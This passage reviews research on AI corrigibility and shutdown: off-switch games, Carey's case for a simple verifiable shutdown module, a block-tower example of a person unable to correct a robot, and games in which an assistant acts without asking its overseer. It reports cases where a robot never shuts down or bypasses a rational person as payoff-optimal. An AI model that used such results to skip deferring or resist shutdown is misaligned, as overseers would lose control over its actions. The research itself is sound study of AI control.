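The theorems in the off-switch and obedience papers don't rule out these failures, because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes. Carey also argues that Milli and colleagues' trial period would miss some errors. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's predictions seem perfect. After the trial, the robot performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it would never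 shut down.

These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

### Replies to the objection

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether such robots should treat a shutdown order as evidence. Those who think they should can reply that a robot with a broad enough model would take the order seriously. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and sets of values is impractical.

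In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. A household robot could rarely be sure that either condition holds.

Other researchers look for obedience that doesn't depend on inferring what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a robot that is already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate, strictly ranked rewards for safety, and tests whether the off switch still works by checking that the system would be off if it waited and then received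 an order to stop. These approaches are closer to Carey's shutdown module than to goal inference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep goal inference but change how the robot interprets people. They show that a person may be unable to correct a robot even when its list of goals is complete. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a two-block tower. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A must place a block at the side, while someone who wants B and ignores the robot's reaction does so half the time. If the robot's belief in A starts at b, a block at the side raises it to

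b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot's updated belief in A is below 50% whenever its starting belief, b, is below one third. A robot that starts with a 25% belief in A reaches only 40%, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and again completes B, so no move by the person will get them shape A.

In their solution, the robot treats the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better to place a block on top, because that would leave the robot in no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A. If the person chooses precisely enough, the robot becomes almost certain of A, whatever it believed at first.

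The person has to be signalling, though. If someone who wants B casually puts a block at the side, this robot will build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. Their proof covers tasks in which the person loses nothing by signalling. They also leave out actions that are "exponentially less likely under all hypotheses", because a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act, so their analysis doesn't cover an order that fits none of the goals the robot considers possible.

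### When the robot and the person know different things

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each have private information. They find that the best joint strategy can involve the robot bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

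| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

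Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is still among the best strategies if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. But giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the best strategy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person makes fewer of the decisions.

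If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best strategies. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more message can change its behaviour from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These strategies give the person the highest payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they may not be the ones the person would want, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. Their analysis covers a single decision with a rational person and no penalty for asking, and they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

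*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and a person who doesn't treat a request as a warning. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot is about to lift a load from a high shelf when its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket. For a safety-conscious operator, lifting the load is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so lifting seems worth 49 points on average.

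The operator would therefore approve the lift if asked. Asking loses 100 points and wouldn't change the outcome, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the lift when asked. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator cares about the hazard, this arrangement scores 96 points more on average, including the 70% of cases in which the shelf is sound.

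An operator who sees enough dropped loads will become suspicious. Tong shows that the robot can speed this up by asking whenever it finds a hazard. Even if the operator approves the first request, the request makes them more cautious next time. In this game the robot can only act or ask, but a robot that could describe the broken bracket could prevent the first accident too.
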